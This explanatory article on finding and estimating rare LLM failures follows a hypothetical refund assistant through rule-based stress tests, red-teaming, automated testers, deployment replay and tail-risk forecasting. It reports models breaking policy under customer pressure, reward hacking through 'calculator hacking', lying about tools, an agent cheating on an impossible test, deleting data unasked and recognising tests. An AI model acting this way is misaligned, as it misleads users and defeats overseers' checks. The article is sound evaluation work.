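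| Where the risk lies | 300 conversations, run once | 300 conversations, run 100 times each | 30,000 conversations, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing | 3% | 95% | 95% |
| 1% of conversations each have a 1% chance of failing | 3% | 85% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 conversations always fails | 3% | 3% | 95% |

If the failure is a rare accident that could happen in any conversation, repeating old conversations is as good a test as running new ones. If the failure needs an unusual input, such as an order that spans two versions of the policy, the team will keep missing it no matter how often it repeats conversations without that input. The team can't tell from clean results which kind of failure it faces, so it can't count 30,000 runs of 300 conversations as 30,000 tests when it applies the rule of three.

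## Searching for failures on purpose

If a failure needs an unusual input, the refund team can write that input instead of waiting for it to turn up in a sample. A random sample contains only one forbidden promise per 10,000 conversations, but a test that recreates the conditions that trigger it might produce one in every 20 attempts. But because the team chose those conditions, the result doesn't measure how often customers receive such a promise.

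hamel.dev suggests reading a random sample first. If that turns up few problems, the next step is a stress test, meaning requests written to check whether the assistant obeys the rules in its prompt.

### Tests for each rule

The simplest stress test is to try to make the assistant break its instructions, one at a time. But some rules aren't written down, and others cover several situations at once.

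In *AgenTest*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that handles both problems for customer-service agents. An LLM collects rules from the agent's prompt and tool definitions, then adds rules that a business of that kind would normally have. In one example, an airline agent adds a bag to another customer's reservation and charges that customer's card. Neither the prompt nor the tool definitions state that customers may change only their own bookings.

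The tool then splits each rule into separate situations. The airline allows a cancellation if the booking is less than a day old, the airline canceled the flight, the ticket is for business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for canceling. That gives four situations in which the agent may cancel and two in which it must not. In those two, the first three conditions are false and the customer has either no insurance or insurance that doesn't cover the reason. A test of a forbidden cancellation must use a booking that meets none of the four conditions. An old booking for a business flight wouldn't work, because the agent would be right to cancel it.

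Each situation becomes a test that specifies the facts, what the customer requests, and what the agent must or must not do. Quan and colleagues produced 551 of these for airline, retail and telecom agents from a successor to τ-bench. When simulated customers just made the request and cooperated, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 6 of the 551 situations. The researchers then added 67 strategies for the customer, such as missing a condition by a narrow margin, stating a false premise, or mentioning an extra item only when asked. With these strategies, the same agents broke the rule in 89 situations, and agents running on Qwen-3.8-Flash broke it in 121. Two of the researchers checked the traces by hand before counting a violation. About 60% of the runs with a violation left no sign of it in the final state of the database, as when the refund assistant makes a forbidden promise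 but never issues a payment.

About 12% of the 551 tests contained an incorrect rule, and the rules the LLM inferred from general knowledge were wrong most often. A person therefore has to check both the rule and the reply. Such tests also can't find problems that break no rule.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

A metamorphic test compares the outputs for two related inputs, so nobody needs to know the right answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to language software as part of a testing method called CheckList. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the answer the same, while a directional test changes it in a way that should move the answer in a particular direction.

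Researchers tested commercial programs that rate whether a text is positive or negative by making two kinds of edits to the text. Replacing one place name with another in tweets about airlines changed the rating from Google's program 20.8% of the time. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" made its rating more positive 34.6% of the time.

For the refund assistant, an invariance test might change the customer's name or add typos. A directional test might move the delivery date from 20 days ago to 40, which should change the answer from yes to no. Husain's work on Lucy includes another kind of paired test, in which one instruction creates a contact and a second looks it up. If the lookup doesn't return exactly one contact, one of the two steps went wrong.

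Invariance tests produce pairs of answers that disagree, but some pairs disagree by chance. If the assistant promises a refund in 10% of runs whatever the customer's name is, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. The team should compare how often answers disagree when the name changes with how often they disagree when the same message is run again. The tests also miss consistent mistakes, since an assistant that promises everyone a refund passes every one of them.

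### Combinations of conditions

A forbidden promise may appear only when several conditions occur together, such as a late return, a gift and a missing order number. The earlier grid of customers, requests and complications had 36 combinations, but ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024.

Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Twelve conversations are enough for the grid of 36, and six are enough for the ten yes-or-no conditions. These tests will include the conditions for any failure that needs only two of them. If the failure needs one particular customer, request and complication, the twelve conversations have only a one-in-three chance of including that combination.

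*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses early test results to choose later tests. The tool can't see the agent's policy, so it learns conditions from the agent's replies, for example when the agent explains a refusal. It then combines each condition with one of 91 ways to vary a test, such as leaving out a required detail. In one experiment, 126 conditions gave 11,466 combinations, of which the tool could try 400. It favored conditions unlike those it had already varied, and types of variation that had produced usable tests.

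The tool wrote nearly 1,200 tests for four agents, and an expert confirmed that an agent was at fault in 12 of the resulting conversations. Ten of those came from varied tests and two from plain ones, although there were about equal numbers of each.

Finding few faults can mean that the agent is good or that the tests are weak. To tell which, *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) adds faults on purpose and checks whether the tests detect them. Lin and colleagues did the same by rewriting rules in the agents' prompts. Their tests caught all eight faults in the airline agent but only four of eight in the retail agent. One missed fault changed the accepted reasons for canceling an order.

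Of the conditions the tests covered, fewer than a quarter were tested both when they held and when they didn't. Both cases are needed because an assistant that refuses every refund would pass every test in which a refund is forbidden. The tool also learns rules from replies, so if the refund assistant regularly told customers, wrongly, that the deadline was 45 days, the tool might accept that as the policy.

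### People who try to make it fail

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. The refund team could ask its specialists to spend an afternoon trying to get refunds they aren't owed. The specialists can change tactics as they go and notice oddities that no rule covers. But their time is expensive, and what they find depends on what they think to try.

Testers can find many more bugs when they have some guidance. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The six who received no guidance averaged 2.2 bugs each that they considered worth fixing. Six others received a list of abilities to test, such as handling negation, and averaged 5.5. The last six also received tools for generating many examples from a template, and averaged 6.2.

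The researchers also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial product that had already been tested many times. The team came up with roughly 30 tests, had time to build about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. Both results come from models older and simpler than today's, but they suggest that a list of rules and conditions to work through could help red-teamers.

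### Language models as testers

An LLM can do some of this work at any hour and on a much larger scale. It writes a scenario, reads the reply and decides what to try next. In Petri, a tool Anthropic released in 2025, a person describes a situation to explore and an LLM holds the conversation. The LLM can also return to an earlier point and try a different message.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for studying a behavior that someone has already identified. One LLM works out what the behavior involves, invents scenarios likely to produce it, and plays the user and any tools. Another scores each conversation from 1 to 10. To check the method, the researchers instructed models to behave oddly in ten ways, such as becoming steadily more cheerful. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the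 ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has gone further and trained models to do the testing. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach them to write realistic prompts that produce a chosen behavior. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) later used automated searches to collect more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six models with public weights. Some were dangerous, while others were ordinary product failures, such as one model making up a name for the user and another answering an English question in Russian.

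Automated testers are also good at finding mistakes in the grader. Chowdhury and colleagues' first grader for harmful advice flagged a suggestion to put ice on the skin. People had to review the search results and correct the grading rules over several rounds. A tester searching for forbidden promises could fill its results with harmless sentences such as "refunds usually take five days."

### Searching recorded conversations

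Once customers use the assistant, the team can also search for failures that have already happened, usually by starting with signals that tend to accompany them. hamel.dev suggests reviewing 10 to 20 traces a week between larger reviews, focusing on unusually long conversations, repeated attempts and anything that automatic monitoring has flagged.

Suppose 1% of refund conversations run past ten turns, and half of the forbidden promises occur in them. Those 1,000 conversations a day contain five promises, so a reviewer who reads only them would find one in every 200 conversations rather than one in every 10,000. The reviewer would miss the other five, which are in the 99,000 shorter conversations. An outlier may also have nothing wrong with it, since some customers just like to chat.

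A reviewer can cluster conversations by content and read a few from each group. Like any diverse sample, these can miss a forbidden promise in an ordinary conversation, because its group would also contain thousands of correct refusals.

A team that has an example of a failure can search for similar conversations, or it can start from a description of the failure. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's tools, describes one called Docent, which turns a plain description of a behavior into detailed rules for recognizing it in a large set of transcripts. Experts can then correct those rules. Like error analysis, both approaches mostly find more examples of failures the team already knows about.

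### From a rule to a permanent test

Suppose the retailer's policy allows a refund if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery, or if an inspection has confirmed a defect. The policy therefore forbids a refund on a late request if the customer reports no defect, or reports one that no inspection has confirmed.

The team tests the second. It creates an order for $120 boots, delivered 40 days ago, with no inspection on record. An LLM plays a customer who wants a refund because the sole has split. The assistant may offer an inspection but must not promise the money. The team runs three versions of the conversation 20 times each:

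| What the customer does | Flagged by the LLM judge | Confirmed by a refund specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Asks once and accepts the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps arguing | 1 | 0 |
| Says an employee has already confirmed the defect | 4 | 3 |

In both false alarms, the assistant said the customer would get the money back if an inspection confirmed the defect, which the policy allows. In the three real failures, it wrote something like, "Since we've confirmed the defect, you'll get your $120 back."

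Next the team changes or removes one detail at a time and reruns the conversation. If the failure still occurs with a different product but stops when the customer no longer mentions the employee, the false claim probably triggers it.

The team saves the order record, the policy, the customer's instructions and the required behavior as a regression test. The assistant failed in only 15% of runs, so a single run would usually pass. Twenty runs have a 96% chance of showing the failure at least once. The team also adds a matching test in which the order record does contain a confirmed inspection, so that a new version of the assistant can't pass both by refusing everyone. A few reworded versions of the test guard against a fix that works for only one sentence. Husain describes how Rechat similarly keeps Lucy's tests up to date by adding new failures as users challenge the assistant and the product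 changes.

### Why the yield is not a failure rate

The share of test conversations that reveal a failure depends on how the team searches. The refund team found three forbidden promises in 60 test conversations, or 5%. If it had tried ten more strategies and none had produced a forbidden promise, it would have found three in 260, or about 1%, with the same assistant.

The same is true of the published results. Quan and colleagues found violations in 89 of 551 situations, but this 16% isn't the share of conversations in which the agents failed, because the researchers counted each situation once, however many runs failed, and their tool favored strategies that had already worked. Bloom reports an "elicitation rate", the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for a behavior. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the model that plays the user can shift Bloom's results substantially.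 When GPT-5 played the user, the model instructed to become more cheerful scored only about 1 point above the ordinary one, compared with about 6 points when other models played the user.

Comparisons between models can mislead for a similar reason. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call the frequencies in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* rough estimates because they adjusted their scenarios to the models they tested. Another model may fail less often only because nobody found the version of the scenario that makes it fail.

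To estimate how often a provoked failure will happen in real use, the team also needs to know how often the conditions for it occur. Chowdhury and colleagues ran their prompts many times and found that some behaviors appeared in 1% of responses and others nearly every time. Those figures apply only to people who send such prompts. If 20 refund customers a day falsely claim that an employee confirmed a defect, and the assistant gives in 15% of the time, those claims account for three of the ten daily promises, but they would account for only about one promise a week if one customer a day made the claim. The 15% is also uncertain, since three failures in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Some methods, such as the one in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), include each prompt's likelihood in the search from the start.

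### Are provoked failures realistic?

A clever tester can make almost any assistant fail, so a team could spend months fixing failures that customers would never encounter. For this reason, hamel.dev advises building automated graders for "errors you discover, not errors you imagine". Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how realistic such tests are. They used Petri to give a coding agent a bug to fix, a test that was impossible to pass, and an instruction not to change the test. An LLM then saw each of these conversations next to a real one and had to pick out the fake. The test conversations passed as real only 4.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of perfect imitations. Giving Petri real prompts, tool definitions and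 code raised this to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the agent cheated.

This is some evidence that the artificial surroundings didn't cause the agent to cheat. But it comes from 50 conversations per setup with one main model, and an older model cheated slightly more often in the realistic versions. Kissane and colleagues call the result preliminary. They also found that real materials helped little when the scenario itself was implausible. Anthropic has tried another remedy, a classifier that checks at each turn whether Petri's tester is behaving realistically.

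Lynch and colleagues argue that a provoked failure matters more if a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use. With 100,000 conversations a day, even a one-in-a-million situation arises about every ten days. A customer could plausibly claim that an employee already approved a refund, but probably wouldn't spend forty messages inventing an inspection department.

The refund team can check by searching its traces for customers who made the claim and reading the assistant's replies. If a thorough search of a month's three million conversations finds no such customers, then by the rule of three, the claim appears in at most about one in a million conversations. At a 15% failure rate, the assistant would make at most about one forbidden promise every two months, so the team could reasonably fix something else first.

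## Replaying recorded conversations through a new version

A deliberate search for failures can't show how often they happen, and a random sample of live conversations covers only the version customers already use. Suppose the refund team wants to move its assistant to a new model and to know the new version's failure rates before any customer talks to it. The team can take recorded conversations, remove the old version's reply from each, and have the new version write one instead.

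Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this method, which they call deployment simulation, on the company's chatbot, ChatGPT (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They compared the method's forecasts with the failure rates they measured after release.

### From a recorded message to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations.
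2. Cut each conversation just after the chosen message and keep everything before the cut.
3. Have the new version write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
5. Fix a grader for each failure mode and count the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real replies and compare the results.

Suppose the customer with the pinching boots requested a refund, gave an order number when the assistant asked for it, and then wrote, "But they only started hurting last week." If step 1 picks this third message, the new version reads the whole exchange, including the old version's two replies, and replies to that message.

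Because the messages are a random sample, nobody has to guess which situations cause trouble, and the share of bad replies is a direct estimate of the failure rate. The estimate will be off if the replay differs from live conditions, if customers write different things after the release, or if the grader misjudges replies.

### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 failure modes. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine were kinds of misbehavior, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it. An LLM judge based on GPT-5 graded only the last reply in each conversation.

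The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before the release in March 2026. They later made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail. The other assumed that every failure rate would stay the same.

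The difficult prompts cover nine kinds of content. With three changes of model, that gives 27 chances to predict whether a rate would rise or fall:

| Change in the real rate | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

On large changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times out of 13, while the difficult prompts missed six times. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would become rarer but which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the scores couldn't show a change in either direction. On small changes, neither method did much better than chance. A team learns which changes were large only after release, so it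 shouldn't expect the simulation to be right 12 times out of 13.

The method also forecasts the rates themselves. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the previous model's rates would probably have correlated well too, because some failure modes were hundreds of times as common as others.

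Assuming no change was in fact hard to beat. If a forecast rate is p, and K of N real replies turn out to be failures, the researchers' score is:

loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

The loss is higher when the forecast gave the actual count a lower probability. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 failure modes, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave no evidence that the simulation was better overall (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer to the real rate for 8 of the 11 failure modes whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A small, constant distortion in the replay matters little when a rate triples, but it is enough to make the simulation less accurate than the no-change forecast when the rate barely changes.

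Three failure modes account for most of the difference in loss. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Failure mode | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast predicted a threefold rise almost exactly, but the other two were in the wrong direction. On average, the simulation did worse than a forecast of no change. It would have beaten that forecast if fabricated facts were left out of the average, and lost by more if lying about tools were left out. One release and 20 failure modes are too few for a firm conclusion.

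The simulation's rate forecasts were more accurate than those from the difficult prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of content, with a p-value of 0.047. But the researchers had corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory. With the original forecasts, which they registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

Making the replay more realistic didn't improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published at the model's release, estimated that about 47 of every 100,000 outputs would violate the harassment policy. The more realistic replay lowered that forecast to 36.5, but the real rate was 63.4.

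### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward during training without doing what its trainers wanted.

Williams and colleagues report that their automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but the result is retrospective and covers only one fairly common behavior. A search of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming their search catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

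The simulation could find a failure mode without accurately predicting its rate. Its GPT-5.4 forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. To find the source of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. If the failure rate in that replay differs from GPT-5.4's real rate, the difference must come from the replay environment or chance, because the inputs come from the same release. If it differs from the rate in the replay on older conversations, the difference must come from the inputs or chance, because the model and the environment are the same.

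Suppose the refund team forecasts that the new version will ask for an order number the customer has already given in 4% of replies, and the real rate is 10%. Replaying conversations recorded after the release through the new version gives 5%. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, which is the product of a factor of 1.25 from the inputs (5% against 4%) and a factor of 2 from the environment (10% against 5%). The team might then discover that the order lookup sometimes times out in live use but never in the replay.

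For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast may be partly luck.

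One suggested way to reduce the error from inputs is to replay the most recent conversations. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during those weeks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simple way to reduce the environment's effect. OpenAI replayed the same recorded conversations through both the new model and the old one, GPT-5.5, and compared the two replays. The ratio between the models' failure rates is still correct if the environment halves both rates, but not if it affects the models differently, as a judge's errors can.

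Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations also let OpenAI measure the environment error before the new release. The median error was a factor of 1.2. The comparison predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer disallowed replies about mental health. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing several categories, so either change could be due to chance. OpenAI couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

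### Replaying conversations that use tools

A realistic environment is much harder to build when the assistant uses tools. If the refund team connected a replay to its live systems, the assistant might refund a customer a second time. Even looking up an order could spoil the test. The record may now show that staff refunded the boots last week, so the new version would refuse the refund for a reason that didn't exist when the customer wrote.

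Williams and colleagues used another LLM to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The LLM had the original conversation, so it could return the same result when the new model made the same request. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of past tool requests and results, and read-only access to network services.

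To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the LLM had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a plausible result can still be wrong. For example, an invented delivery date might look normal but lead to a forbidden promise instead of a correct refusal.

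OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which the judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models worked with simulated tools, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

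The refund assistant needs only a few tools, so its team may not need an LLM to simulate them. If the team saved each order record and policy as it was on the day of the conversation, ordinary code can return the saved copies. A dummy payment tool can record the request and report success without moving money. An LLM would be useful only when the new version requests something the old one never looked up.

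### Why models rarely take a replay for a test

According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some tests of their behavior.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as tests or not. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conversations from traditional evals. Its reasoning referred to obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabeled as tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

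A replay has few signs that it is a test, because a real user wrote every message in it. In tests that the refund team invents, a customer called "Test User" with order number 12345 might let the model recognize the test.

The researchers also looked for signs of test awareness in the reasoning the model writes before answering. The model reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. In traditional evals, the figure ranged from 0.8% to 76%. But in all these comparisons GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, which is the easiest case.

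The coding replay with GPT-6 Astra was less reassuring. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original recordings. The recordings came from a mixture of models, so differences between models, rather than the replay, may explain part of the gap. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognized the test, though a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

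### Public conversations as a substitute

A team without its own recordings could replay someone else's. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, gathered by giving users free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models. Forecasts based on these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

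Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the replay reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate. But individual forecasts could be far off, and the range that covered 95% of them ran from about 11 times too low to about 11 times too high. By one measure, errors were about 37 times as large for failures related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for other failures. WildChat conversations are mostly short, and about two-thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages.

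Sheahan and Carroll also tried a version of this method that an outside team could copy. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, had also scored 11 of these models, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models, and that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults rather than dangerous ones.

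The refund team could use a replay like this to choose among models, but not to estimate how often a model would make forbidden promises, because WildChat's users weren't asking for refunds under the retailer's policy.

### What a smaller team can copy

The basic method requires only saved conversations, a grader and a way to run the new version on those conversations. How much a team can learn from it depends mostly on traffic. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and most teams have far fewer messages than OpenAI.

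The forbidden promise is also rarer per reply than per conversation. If the refund assistant writes four replies in an average conversation, ten promises a day among 400,000 replies is a rate of 1 in 40,000. The team would have to replay about 120,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing one. Generating and grading the replies at 2 cents each would cost $2,400, and a judge with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 1,200 replies that people would then have to read. To detect a doubling of the rate with 80% power, the team would need to replay about 940,000 messages through each version.

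Replay is much more practical for measuring common failures. A company with 200 conversations a day could replay 2,000 messages from the past few weeks. If the new version gave an unclear explanation in 3% of its replies, the sampling error would be about 0.75 percentage points either way. The company should also replay the same messages through its current version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, and keep the graders and replay software unchanged until it has checked the forecast against live use.

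Privacy rules reduce the number of usable conversations and can make the sample less representative. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details automatically. They left out business accounts and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. If the refund team did the same, it would lose the conversations in which customers send photos of split soles and the assistant has to decide what to do about a claimed defect. If the new model runs on another company's servers, the replay sends customers' messages there, so the retailer needs to check that its privacy terms allow this.

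The single-turn design is a more serious problem for the refund assistant. Suppose the new version tends to open with "Let me see what I can do," which encourages customers to keep pushing until it promises a refund. In the replay, the old version has already written the opening, perhaps as a firm refusal, so the new version is less likely to promise a refund. But if the old version promised a refund early in the conversation, the new one may repeat the promise, and the replay will count a failure that the new version might not have made if it had written all the assistant's replies.

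Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary, and most people who use ChatGPT aren't bargaining with it. OpenAI also runs tests for mental health and self-harm in which a simulated user continues the conversation and graders check every reply, because some problems emerge only in long exchanges. The refund team could similarly start with a real customer's first message and have an LLM play the customer from there. They would have to tell the LLM to argue, since simulated users rarely do so by default.

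## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to sample

A replay can only measure failures that happen often enough to appear in it. To learn about rarer ones, the refund team can run each conversation many times instead of once. A conversation that passes a single run might fail 1% of the time or once in a million runs, and knowing which helps the team predict how the assistant will do on far more conversations than they can test.

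### A chance of failure for every input

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines an input's elicitation probability as the chance that the input produces a given failure. If the assistant answers the same message 10,000 times and makes a forbidden promise in 20 of the answers, the message's elicitation probability for that failure is about 0.2%.

Inputs that look safe after one run often have a small chance of failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 64%. Some of the increase may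 be false alarms, because an LLM judge graded the answers, and a judge that wrongly flags 1 answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests.

Measuring the probability of a rare failure by repeated runs is slow, because it takes about 10,000 runs to estimate a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within roughly 30%.

A team that can see the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of one exact reply without generating it, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If "Refund" has a 0.2% chance of being the first token and "approved" has a 50% chance of following it, the reply has a 0.1% chance of starting with "Refund approved". But other wordings, such as "Your money is on its way", may also be forbidden promises, so the chance of one wording is usually much lower than the elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues relied on exact answers and telltale keywords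 for most of their tests of harmful requests, and used repeated runs in a smaller test.

### From the ten riskiest inputs to a forecast

Suppose the refund team picks 1,000 recorded messages at random and measures the elicitation probability of each. To keep the example simple, each conversation has one message and one reply. The method of Jones and colleagues then has four steps:

1. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Riskier messages have higher scores.
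2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out S, the share of messages that score at least as high. S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points: ln S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the highest score among n messages, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the fitted line gives the tenth-riskiest message an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the riskiest one 1%. Then a is about −5.68 and b is about −15.58. For a day's 100,000 messages, ψ = −(11.51 − 15.58)/(−5.68), or about −0.72, which corresponds to a probability of 13%:

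| Messages | Highest score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Fitted to measurements |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Fitted to measurements |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% | Forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line once the scores are high enough. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with language model training, where a similar quantity improves predictably with more computation. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the team should plot its ten points before trusting the forecast.

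Finding the ten riskiest of 1,000 messages by running each one 10,000 times would cost $200,000 at 2 cents a run. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on messages that seem unlikely to be among the riskiest. But a message that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all of its first 100 runs, so a team that stops then could easily drop a message that matters.

Short runs can also make some messages look riskier than they are. If every message had the same 1% chance of failing and the team ran each one 100 times, the ten with the most failures would almost certainly have at least four each. The forecast would then extend a trend that was due only to chance. Rerunning those ten messages would reveal the mistake.

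### The riskiest message and the whole day

Jones and colleagues distinguish two kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n inputs. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one failure occurs when each input runs once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In the example, the worst-query risk for a day is 13%, but the aggregate risk is almost 100%, because the assistant makes ten forbidden promises a day on average. If the line holds, the riskiest 1% of messages account for about five of them. The other five come from messages that each have less than a 0.1% chance of producing one, so blocking the worst message would hardly reduce the total. Worst-query risk matters more if customers can share a message that gets the assistant to make a forbidden promise.

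The line can also show how many messages exceed a chosen level of risk, which Jones and colleagues call the behavior frequency. Here, about 1 message in 51,000, or about two a day, would have an elicitation probability above 10%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk among up to 90,000 others.

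Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

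An average error of 1.7 is large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. For forecasts of 10,000 requests, the average error fell from 2.15 to 1.29 as the number of measured requests rose from 100 to 1,000. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 requests had an average error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

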